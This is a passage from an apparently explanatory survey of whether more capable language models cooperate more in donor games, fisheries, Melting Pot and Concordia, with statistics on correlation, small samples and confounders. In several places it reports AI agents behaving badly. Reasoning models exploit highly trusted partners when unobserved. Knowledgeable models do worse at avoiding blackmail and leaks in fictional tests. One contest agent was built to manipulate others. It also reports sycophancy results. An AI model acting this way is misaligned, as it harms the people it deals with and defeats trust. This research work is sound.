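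Claude's agents may be better at punishing free riders by withholding gifts from them. This depends largely on task competence, because a donor must read the trace and adjust its gift. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, though Vallinder and Hughes consider the effect quite weak. When they cut the trace to a single gift, Claude's improvement shrank and Gemini's disappeared, which suggests that the agents used the longer trace.

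Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One from the tenth generation weighted the three gifts in the trace at 76%, 19% and 5%, and cut donations to recipients who had given less than 24%. The added complexity was not always a sign of skill, since the same strategy called for larger gifts in the final 14% of rounds, which no agent could do without knowing how many rounds there were.

New agents modify the survivors' advice, and each model may do so with a consistent bias. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Such a bias could raise or lower scores over the generations even if generous agents were no more likely to survive. It would mainly reflect disposition, since it is a tendency in what the model writes when asked for a strategy. GPT-4o's bias could also show that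 it understood its instructions well, since each agent was instructed to maximise its own resources and told that only the best half would survive.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2024 design can't rule out bias in how strategies are rewritten, and show how to test for it. Their agents all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solve arithmetic problems. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program replaces it with a copy of a profitable agent that has an altered prompt. When wrong answers were fined, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control condition, the program chose at random which agents to remove and which prompts to copy, so success gave no advantage.

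Accuracy in the control condition still rose from 38% to 67%, about half the rise seen with selection. The control's rise is not statistically significant after correction (*p* = 0.117, from ten runs), but it is large enough to show why a control is needed. The equivalent control in the donor game would be to choose the six survivors at random. If Claude's societies still became more generous, punishing free riders would explain little of their success.

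### Capability and GPT-4o's change of rank

Three models are too few to establish a correlation between cooperation and general capability. They can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would agree perfectly by chance one time in six.

The match between resource score and capability is imperfect in any case. A full run cost $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, compared with $6.90 with GPT-4o and $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If price is a rough guide to capability, the most capable model, Claude, scored highest, but the least capable, Gemini, scored higher than GPT-4o. Three of the six possible rankings would match the order of prices at least this well.

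GPT-4o's last place is more informative, because the same model came first in GovSim. The two rankings are not directly comparable, since GovSim tested older Claude models but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet or any version of Gemini, and a newer rival might have beaten GPT-4o there too. Still, GPT-4o's agents sustained GovSim's fishery in every run and drifted towards mutual defection in all five runs of the donor game. A model with a general disposition to cooperate, strong enough to show in any social dilemma, would not produce both results.

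A lack of skill doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's low score either. The donor game needs less calculation than the fishery, and GPT-4o wrote precise rules for it. One of its tenth-generation strategies is competent enough but stingy. It starts with a 6% gift, raises it by 7% if anyone in the trace gave more than half, and never gives more than 42%.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o is cautious with resources in both games. In GovSim, its agents caught much less than the lake could replace, which kept the fish alive. In the donor game, caution means keeping one's units, and Vallinder and Hughes describe GPT-4o's societies as increasingly untrusting and risk-averse. The same caution would produce a high survival rate in GovSim and a low resource score in the donor game. Agents in GovSim can also talk and don't compete for survival, and these differences could also matter. No experiment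 has yet varied these features one at a time for GPT-4o.

Vallinder and Hughes warn that models may behave quite differently in other social dilemmas, partly because a particular game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. But they think their experiment refutes the idea that all language models can evolve cooperation as people have.

### Reputation experiments with newer models

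Later studies test newer models under different rules. Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms for encouraging cooperation, including reputation, on six models. Without a mechanism, every model, large or small, defected throughout. Because they all behaved the same way, no relation between capability and cooperation could appear. Binding contracts and mediators that make decisions on the players' behalf were the most effective mechanisms, and reputation was less effective.

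*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game closer to the 2024 one. Donors either give a fixed amount or refuse, there are no generations, and each agent aims to maximise its own long-run payoff. In one version, only the donor and the recipient know what happened. In the other, the recipient also posts a public message about the donor, called "gossip" in the study.

Zhu and colleagues prove that selfish players have no reason to give if they know when the game will end, or if nobody else learns of their gifts. In an endless game with gossip, giving can be in everyone's interest if *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *c* is the amount the donor gives up, *b* is the amount the recipient gains, and *γ* measures how much a player values the next round compared with the present one. If *b* is twice *c*, *γ* must be at least one half. The table shows how often each model gave in the endless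 game.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

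Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely and aren't inherently less cooperative. Other results support this. When the number of rounds was known, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models still gave often. The reasoning models also responded more strongly to changes in *γ*.

The table gives little support to the claim that stronger models cooperate more. With gossip, the four chat models gave 87% of the time on average and the four reasoning models 85%. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and with thinking off, and the difference was only six percentage points. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, gave more than any other model, and with gossip it gave more than all but one. Its giving without gossip could reflect a tendency to cooperate, or a failure to infer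 that giving would not be rewarded.

Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 0 or 1 and didn't say what the digits meant. Even after learning that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models did worse than with full messages. Agents willing to reward generous players may therefore still score low in a reputation game because of how the test conveys reputations.

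*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to reputation when there are no later rounds to plan for. Five small open models each played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers with a public score between −5 and 5. The three reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for the two ordinary chat models. When the stranger had no visible reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the chat models 20%, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues' results without gossip would suggest.

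Jung and colleagues also told agents in some rounds that future partners would see their choice, and in others that it would stay anonymous. This changes the incentive to cooperate but not the difficulty of the game. Making choices public raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points in the reasoning models and 4 in the chat models. In anonymous rounds, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so would not harm the agent's own reputation.

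## What the Melting Pot and Concordia contests can and cannot show

In GovSim and the donor game, most agents interact only with copies of themselves. Curvo and colleagues tested mixed groups and found that a high score may not last once a different model joins. Melting Pot and Concordia, two related sets of tests, place agents with unfamiliar partners, and researchers have held a public contest with each.

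### Substrates and co-players

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) designed the tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* for reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. These agents start without knowing the rules of a game and learn by trial and error which actions bring reward.

Every Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game's physical world, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a group of co-players that the researchers trained beforehand to behave in particular ways. Developers can let their agents practise with one another in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test.

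In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the mode tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few outsiders present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the others' conventions. Another mode fills every place with copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do the work.

In the game Clean Up, for example, seven players eat apples that stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river takes time away from eating. One resident scenario puts four tested agents with three players who never clean, so the four do well only if some of them clean. In a visitor scenario, three tested agents join four players who do little except clean. Leibo and colleagues write that "the right choice" for the visitors is to eat the apples and leave the cleaning to the others.

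That advice follows from the scoring rule, which averages the reward of the tested agents alone. Harm to the background players lowers the score only if it also lowers the tested agents' reward. The rule has a large effect in a prisoner's dilemma where one tested agent joins seven players who always cooperate. Agents trained on their own reward with an algorithm called A3C scored 30.9 there, while agents trained on the whole group's reward with the same algorithm scored 5.7. When each kind played only among itself, the agents trained on their own reward scored 7.1 and those trained on the group's reward scored 20.0.

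In another scenario, one tested agent joins seven players who cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy is probably to cooperate until shortly before the end, then defect when it is too late for the others to retaliate. An agent that cooperated only while others could punish it would therefore do very well.

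The researchers also propose measuring what the background players earn. On average, these players earned more alongside agents that had learned from group reward. The background players' earnings are closer to a measure of disposition than the main score is, because they reflect how the tested agents' behaviour affected others.

### Commons Harvest with two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning lets researchers set an agent's objective directly, which is hard to do with a language model. Leibo and colleagues used three algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, and with each they trained one set of agents on individual reward and another on the group's average reward. The algorithm is a rough proxy for competence and the type of reward is a rough proxy for disposition, so the results show how each affects the score.

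In Commons Harvest, sixteen players pick apples that grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so a patch picked bare stays bare. Players can also zap one another, which removes the victim from the game for a while. On the open map, everybody can reach every patch. On the closed map, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend. Each cell of the table gives the score with individual reward first, then the score with group reward.

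| Map and co-players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no outsiders | 16.1 / 51.2 | 16.2 / 64.0 | 16.3 / 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Open, two outsiders who zap | 16.1 / 16.4 | 16.1 / 23.7 | 16.2 / 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Open, six outsiders who zap | 16.7 / 5.5 | 16.7 / 10.4 | 15.9 / 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Closed, no outsiders | 50.6 / 16.8 | 52.9 / 27.6 | 99.4 / 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed, two outsiders who zap | 48.3 / 13.3 | 47.6 / 28.6 | 96.8 / 26.0 | 0.2 |
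| Closed, six outsiders who zap | 42.5 / 8.0 | 37.0 / 19.2 | 91.4 / 16.3 | 0.0 |

On the open map without outsiders, the type of reward mattered most. Agents trained on individual reward scored about 16 regardless of the algorithm, which fits earlier findings that selfish learners exhaust an open commons. Training on group reward raised the score three- or fourfold.

The closed map gives nearly the opposite result. Agents trained on group reward scored between a quarter and about half as much as those trained on individual reward. V-MPO agents trained on individual reward scored almost twice as much as A3C agents trained the same way. A player who holds a room can count on its future harvests, so even a selfish player gains by leaving some apples unpicked so that more grow.

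Group reward may have lowered scores on the closed map partly by making the game harder to learn. Leibo and colleagues note that when players share rewards, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and it may learn to be lazy because others' work earns it rewards. The type of reward therefore affects both competence and disposition, and this experiment does not fully separate them. The researchers also trained each version only once per substrate, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

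On the open map, outsiders reduced the advantage of training on group reward. Agents trained this way still did slightly or clearly better than the others when there were two outsiders, but they did worse when there were six. Agents that have practised only with cooperators may never learn to protect a patch.

On the open map without outsiders, the random agents scored 30, almost twice as much as the trained selfish agents, presumably because they picked apples too slowly to destroy the patches. The random agents had no skill and no inclination to hold back, but a ranking by score alone would rate them as more cooperative than the selfish agents.

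### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

Twenty-three teams entered the Melting Pot contest of 2023, and the organisers tested their agents on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later examined which abilities lay behind the scores. They used a statistical method called a measurement layout, which starts from labels for what each scenario demands of an agent, such as following a convention. In the simplest case, the probability of success is

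*P*(success) = *σ*(*ability* − *demand*)

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If an entry scores well in scenarios that demand a certain ability, the estimate of that ability goes up. If it scores well where the labels show no such demand, the method raises a separate estimate of its base chance of success.

The best entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial abilities, meaning abilities that help an agent do well in cooperative settings. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated cooperative abilities. The contest's organisers also reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues infer that at least one leading team may have optimised for situations where cooperation was unnecessary. This inference depends on the accuracy of the labels, which they think need improvement, but it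 is a good reason not to treat the contest ranking as a ranking of cooperativeness.

### Language models in Commons Harvest

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) adapted Commons Harvest for language-model agents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reading the map as a grid of symbols, so the researchers described nearby objects in sentences with coordinates. GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection, and GPT-4 chose the actions. Because every agent used this combination, the study doesn't compare models.

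In the main experiment, three agents shared six apple trees. The researchers told the agents to be cooperative, told them to be selfish, or gave them no personality, and ran ten simulations of each version. Agents with no personality earned the most, followed by those told to be selfish and then those told to be cooperative.

The agents told to cooperate did badly mainly because they seldom attacked anybody. They attacked less often than the other agents, but zapping is the only direct way in this game to stop a player who is stripping the trees. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that language models appear to equate cooperation with not attacking. The instructions had little effect on how often agents moved towards the last apple on a tree, although taking it kills the tree.

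The agents were much better at choosing whom to attack in another version, where the researchers announced that an agent called Pedro was selfish. The other two agents aimed 86% of their attacks at him. They could punish a known over-harvester, but in the earlier runs they would have had to identify one themselves.

An instruction to cooperate thus lowered the score of agents whose competence stayed the same. If the score were a good measure of willingness to cooperate, the instruction should not have lowered it, even though one sentence in a prompt may not make agents much more willing to cooperate.

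### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest that applied the Melting Pot design to language-model agents. In Concordia, agents state in ordinary language what they want to do. A program called the game master, which also uses a language model, decides what happens as a result. The contest had five substrates:

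- **Pub Coordination.** Friends try to meet at the same pub, although they prefer different ones and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling.** Merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **State Formation.** The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and need the support of their own villagers.
- **Labor Collective Action.** Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but a worker who stays on the job still earns that day's pay.
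- **Reality Show.** Contestants play prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, and can talk before they choose.

Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. They had practised on public scenarios, but the organisers evaluated the agents on 14 others, with changes to the setting, the number of players and the co-players. A language model assigned scores based on the outcomes, and the organisers rescaled them so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest.

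The average score was 0.426. Like GovSim's survival rate, it measures outcomes, not how often agents chose to cooperate. Averages varied greatly between scenarios, with one close to 0.9 but most below 0.5.

Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Most entries did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse, so a more elaborate scaffold often did not improve results.

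The organisers had labelled the skills that each substrate required before the contest. Requirements for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues also used measurement layouts to estimate individual agents' abilities. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Both skills are mainly matters of competence. An agent can use persuasion to reach a fair agreement or to get others to take on more of the burden.

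Several teams reported that their agents did much better on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues therefore caution that the low scores may be due to overfitting, in which developers adapt an agent too closely to the practice scenarios, and may not show the limit of what language models can do.

### One model with many scaffolds

Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and the teams supplied only the scaffold. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

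*π* = LLM(*f*(*o*))

where *o* is what the agent observes, *f* is the scaffold that turns the observation into a prompt, and LLM is the model that answers it. Each team wrote its own *f*, but the model was always the same. The organisers wanted to stop richer teams from gaining an advantage with a better model, and to remove model capability as a confounder, that is, as another possible cause of differences between entries.

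Using the same model throughout is a sensible way to compare scaffolds, but it means the contest can't show whether stronger models cooperate more. Some teams tried Gemma models of different sizes during development, but the contest report gives no scores for those trials.

The contest shows how much results can differ between entries that use the same model. The organisers ranked entries by Elo, a chess rating system based on results against other players. Ratings in the first stage of the final evaluation ranged from 1,412 to 1,588. On the usual Elo scale, the top entry would be expected to score about 73% against the bottom one.

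The scaffolds gave the same model very different ways of making decisions. The winning entry looked for common ground with the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. The third-placed entry rated each option by its potential losses. Others tried to infer their partners' beliefs and goals, or chose among several "expert" personalities depending on the opponent. One entry was designed to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them.

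The programmers' skills seem to have mattered too. In a survey of the teams, finishing near the top correlated at 0.81 with self-rated coding ability and at 0.95 with experience with open-source code. Only twenty teams answered and they rated themselves, so the exact figures are unreliable. They still suggest that a cooperation score may partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the scaffold.

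An entry's rank also depended on its co-players. In the last stage, the top five entries and the baseline played against one another. The first-stage leader, in2ai_megamind, had the lowest Elo rating of the six, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth. It had the same scaffold and model as in the first stage but different co-players.

These results matter for studies that do compare models, including GovSim and the donor game. Such studies usually run every model in one scaffold, but a different scaffold might help some models more than others and change their ranking. A better test would run several models in each of several scaffolds, with the same co-players. If stronger models scored higher in every scaffold, it would be much safer to attribute the difference to the models.

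### Cooperative intelligence as an ability

Smith and colleagues want to measure what they call cooperative intelligence. They start with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They add a wide range of co-players and concentrate on goals that leave both the agent and its partners better off. Their scenarios are meant to reward an agent if, and only if, it can use opportunities for such mutual gains.

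On this definition, competence is part of what the test measures rather than a source of error. A generous merchant who can't find a price that suits both sides still lacks some cooperative intelligence. Tilli's difficulty in telling cooperativeness from general reasoning is a problem for people who want to measure disposition, but an organiser who wants to know which agents can bring about good agreements doesn't need to separate the two.

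The design, however, makes it harder to infer an agent's disposition from its score. Because the scenarios reward cooperation, a selfish agent that understands them will cooperate as readily as a benevolent one. Researchers could distinguish the two only by changing the incentives. A few Concordia scenarios did include co-players who offered no opportunity to cooperate, but both kinds of agent have reason to protect themselves from such partners, so these scenarios don't distinguish them either.

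If the score is the agent's own return, it can understate or overstate how cooperative an agent is in the strike. A loyal worker who strikes every day but persuades nobody else to join loses pay and wins no raise. A worker who talks enough colleagues into striking and then goes to work could collect both the day's pay and the higher wage, and so score higher than the loyal worker.

The contest's formal protocol would score these workers differently, since it rates an agent by the proportion of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. But the organisers ranked agents by their returns. They argue this is reasonable because defection usually reduced an agent's own return as well as the group's. That may be true of most scenarios, but some entrants complained that the ratings did not always match intuitive ideas of cooperation. One team described its agent as adversarial and built it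 to manipulate the reasoning of others.

Some evidence also suggests that considerate agents did better. Smith and colleagues had a language model read the agents' logs and rate traits such as fairness and empathy from 1 to 5, and agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher returns. But the logs may have shown how well each agent was doing, which could have influenced the ratings. The ratings also describe behavior in games that mostly rewarded cooperation, where even a selfish agent, such as a merchant who wants a deal, has good reason to sound fair.

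## Measuring general capability and its correlation with cooperation

A test of whether stronger models cooperate more has to compare different models, unlike the Concordia contest. Each model therefore needs a general capability score as well as a cooperation score. Researchers usually use a single number for capability and compute its correlation with the cooperation score.

### Reducing general capability to one number

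The simplest measure is the score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Both take little compute to run and are easy to interpret, but they cover a narrow range of skills, and an agent in a fishery needs planning more than knowledge of chemistry. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) average the two scores and describe the result as a measure of static knowledge, not of tool use or planning.

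On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. The ratings cover whatever people choose to ask, including tasks that no benchmark contains. But voters may also reward a friendly tone or a tidy layout, and they judge a short exchange rather than twelve months of decisions about managing a lake. Yadav and colleagues used these ratings to measure capability and found a correlation of 0.16 with group performance.

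A broader measure combines many benchmarks into a weighted sum:

*capability score* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Here *z*₁ is the model's score on the first benchmark, rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread, and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible along a single line, called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, this line captures most of the differences between the models.

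The first principal component leaves out any skill that varies independently of the others, and any skill that no benchmark in the set tests. The scores are also relative to the models in the sample, so a score of 2 in one study can't be compared directly with a score of 2 in another.

### The Safetywashing procedure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Safetywashing* to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. Safetywashing is their word for presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. Their procedure has five steps.

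1. Collect the results of 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, school arithmetic and everyday common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average across the models is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Find the first principal component and use it to give each model a capability score.
4. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale if necessary so that a higher score means a safer model.
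5. Compute the rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores.

The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark results. Capability scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores had a correlation of 89.7% with MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, but only 61.5% with MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They are therefore a rather poor measure of mathematical ability, one of the skills most relevant to the fishery.

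To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues measured how strongly the capability benchmarks correlated with one another. The average correlation was 67.5%, and they treated anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
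| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
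| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

These figures describe models that are now well out of date, but the pattern is relevant to cooperation. As capability increased, scores rose on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, but fell on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which look at what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest distinguishing knowledge from propensity, much as one might distinguish task competence from cooperative disposition. They warn against relying on their distinction without measuring each new benchmark.

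The table lists Chatbot Arena as a safety benchmark because developers often treat satisfying human preferences as a form of alignment. Yadav and colleagues used its ratings to measure capability. The ratings agree only moderately with the twelve benchmarks (62.1%), so another measure of capability could have given them a different correlation.

Ren and colleagues did not include a social dilemma, and nobody seems to have run their full procedure on one since. In the closest recent study, Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents that use tools. A model's combined MMLU and GPQA score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at multi-step retail tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios.

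### Pearson and rank correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient, *r*, measures how closely the points on a graph of two scores follow a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x* and *y* are a model's two scores, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages across models. Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, replaces each score by its place in the order. If there are no ties, it equals

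*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models.

Five hypothetical models play the donor game, and each always gives away a fixed share of its resources. The final resources below follow from those shares and the rules of the 2024 experiment.

| Model | Capability | Share given | Final resources | Cooperation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
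| A | 1 | 20% | 37 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 50% | 394 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 44% | 238 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 60% | 931 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 80% | 5,413 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.94 between capability and the share given, but 0.79 between capability and final resources. The agents' behaviour is the same in both cases, but model E's huge total makes the second relationship less linear. The rank correlation is 0.90 in both cases. Only B and C are out of order, each by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* = 1 − 12/120.

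Rank correlation is therefore safer for scores that grow exponentially, as in the donor game, or have no natural unit. But it ignores the size of the differences, so a strong correlation can accompany a change too small to matter. Ren and colleagues, for example, note that MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed from one model to the next, even though their order was related to capability.

### Small samples

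A correlation from a few models says little about models in general. Fisher's transformation gives a rough measure of the uncertainty by converting *r* to a scale on which the sampling error is nearly constant:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.16 and *n* = 8:

- *z* = ½ ln(1.16/0.84) = 0.161
- the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447
- the 95% interval for *z* is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038
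- converting back to *r* gives −0.61 to 0.78.

The results from the eight models are thus consistent with either a strong positive or a strong negative correlation between capability and performance. If the observed correlation stayed the same, about 29 models would be needed to rule out a true correlation above 0.5, and about 150 to rule out zero. Even with 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, a correlation at the 40% cut-off has a confidence interval from about zero to 0.68.

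Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.02) between two safety scores across 18 models. When they had only seven of these models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. They then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

One extreme model can also produce much of a correlation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) recomputes its correlations with each model left out in turn. The link between capability and harmful behaviour depended heavily on the weakest model, Qwen-0.5B. The same check is easy to run on a cooperation test, and a correlation that disappears when one model is removed does not show a general relationship between capability and cooperation.

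### Floor and ceiling effects

The correlation is undefined if every model gets the same score, because the formula then divides by zero. If only a few models score differently from the rest, those few determine the result.

Six open models appear in both GovSim's main results and the capability table in *Safetywashing*, assuming that the two studies used the same versions. From most to least capable, they are Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen-110B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-72B and Mistral-7B. Only Qwen-110B had a survival rate above zero, so the rank correlation between capability and survival rate, 0.13, depends entirely on that model's place in the order. The correlation would have been 0.65 if Llama-3-70B had been the only model to survive, and −0.65 if Mistral-7B had.

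A ceiling effect causes the same problem. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout all cooperated at least 99.9% of the time, regardless of how much history they could see. These models differ in size and capability, but we can't tell from these scores whether they also differ in their willingness to cooperate. GPT-OSS-20B, the fourth model, cooperated 87% of the time with no history and 25% with the longest. Any correlation across the four models would depend almost entirely on where GPT-OSS-20B ranks in capability.

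Software may hide the problem by printing a number anyway. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) compares how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers. It reports a correlation of 0 for a model that answered every question in one test correctly. The model gave no wrong answers to compare with its right ones, so a reader would be mistaken to take the 0 as evidence that the two skills are unrelated.

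### Models from the same maker

Fisher's interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that each model is an independent observation. Models from one maker often share training data and methods, and sometimes descend from the same earlier model. Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are different sizes of Qwen1.5, and four of the eight in Yadav and colleagues' sample come from OpenAI. If a maker's training makes all its models unusually generous, four of them provide little more evidence about how capability relates to cooperation than one would.

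Wang and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one maker at a time. The correlation between their two safety scores changed from 0.02 to −0.22 or 0.39, depending on the maker they removed. Confidence intervals can also mislead. On the first nine models in the same study, MMLU scores correlated at 0.85 with how reliably a model recognised harmless behaviour, and Fisher's formula gives an interval of about 0.43 to 0.97 for the true value. With 20 models the correlation was 0.16, so the early models were evidently not a random sample of the later ones.

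Combining makers can also reverse a trend. Suppose makers P and Q each release three models.

| Model | Maker | Capability | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P | 1 | 30% |
| P2 | P | 2 | 20% |
| P3 | P | 3 | 10% |
| Q1 | Q | 4 | 80% |
| Q2 | Q | 5 | 70% |
| Q3 | Q | 6 | 60% |

Among each maker's models, cooperation falls by ten points with each step up in capability, so Pearson's correlation is −1. Across all six models the correlation is 0.69, but only because Q's models are both more capable and more cooperative than P's. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

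Someone choosing among these six models can reasonably expect a more capable one to cooperate more. But among those from the same maker, the more capable models cooperate less, and this comparison is more relevant to what happens when a maker improves its model.

If one maker's models become more cooperative and another's less, combining them can also hide both trends. Affonso reports such opposite trends at Google and OpenAI. Averaging has a similar effect in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which varies the size of the payoffs and plots each model's cooperation. The models' curves have an average pairwise correlation of −0.10, so much of the movement in each cancels out.

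### Confounders, mediators and the definition of a score

Even a correlation across many independent models would not explain why capability and cooperation scores rise together. At least three explanations are possible, and they require different analyses.

General capability may be a confounder, a common cause that makes two scores correlate even though neither affects the other. Suppose that models with high survival rates in the fishery also finish the donor game with more resources. A willingness to cooperate could explain both results, but so could greater capability alone. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses a similar problem in tests of how well models handle unfamiliar data. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on every unfamiliar dataset too, so results on two unfamiliar datasets can correlate merely because both reflect overall performance.

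A confounder of capability's effect on cooperation must be a third factor that influences both. For example, a developer might spend heavily on extra training that improves a model's reasoning and separately teaches it to be considerate. Capability and cooperation would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Task competence may be a mediator, a step through which capability affects the score. A more capable model does better arithmetic, so its agents work out a safe catch and the fish survive. Capability causes the higher survival rate in this case, but that does not show that it also made the agents more willing to share.

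Competence may also be part of how a test defines its score. Ren and colleagues give a clear example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is a sum of two parts:

*Brier score* = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. A lower score is better. Suppose one model states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, which scores worse only because fewer of its answers are correct.

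Ren and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy and calibration on MMLU questions. It was 95.5% when they measured calibration with the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) and 20.1% when they used a measure based only on the first part of that score. A survival rate also mixes disposition with competence, but no formula separates them as neatly.

The choice of score matters just as much in Wang and colleagues' agent tests. In one, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The share of safe records it labelled correctly correlated only 0.16 with MMLU. Scoring the same answers by averaging performance on safe and unsafe records raised the correlation to 0.71.

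### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related if a third quantity were the same for every model. For scores *x* and *y* and a third quantity *z*, it is

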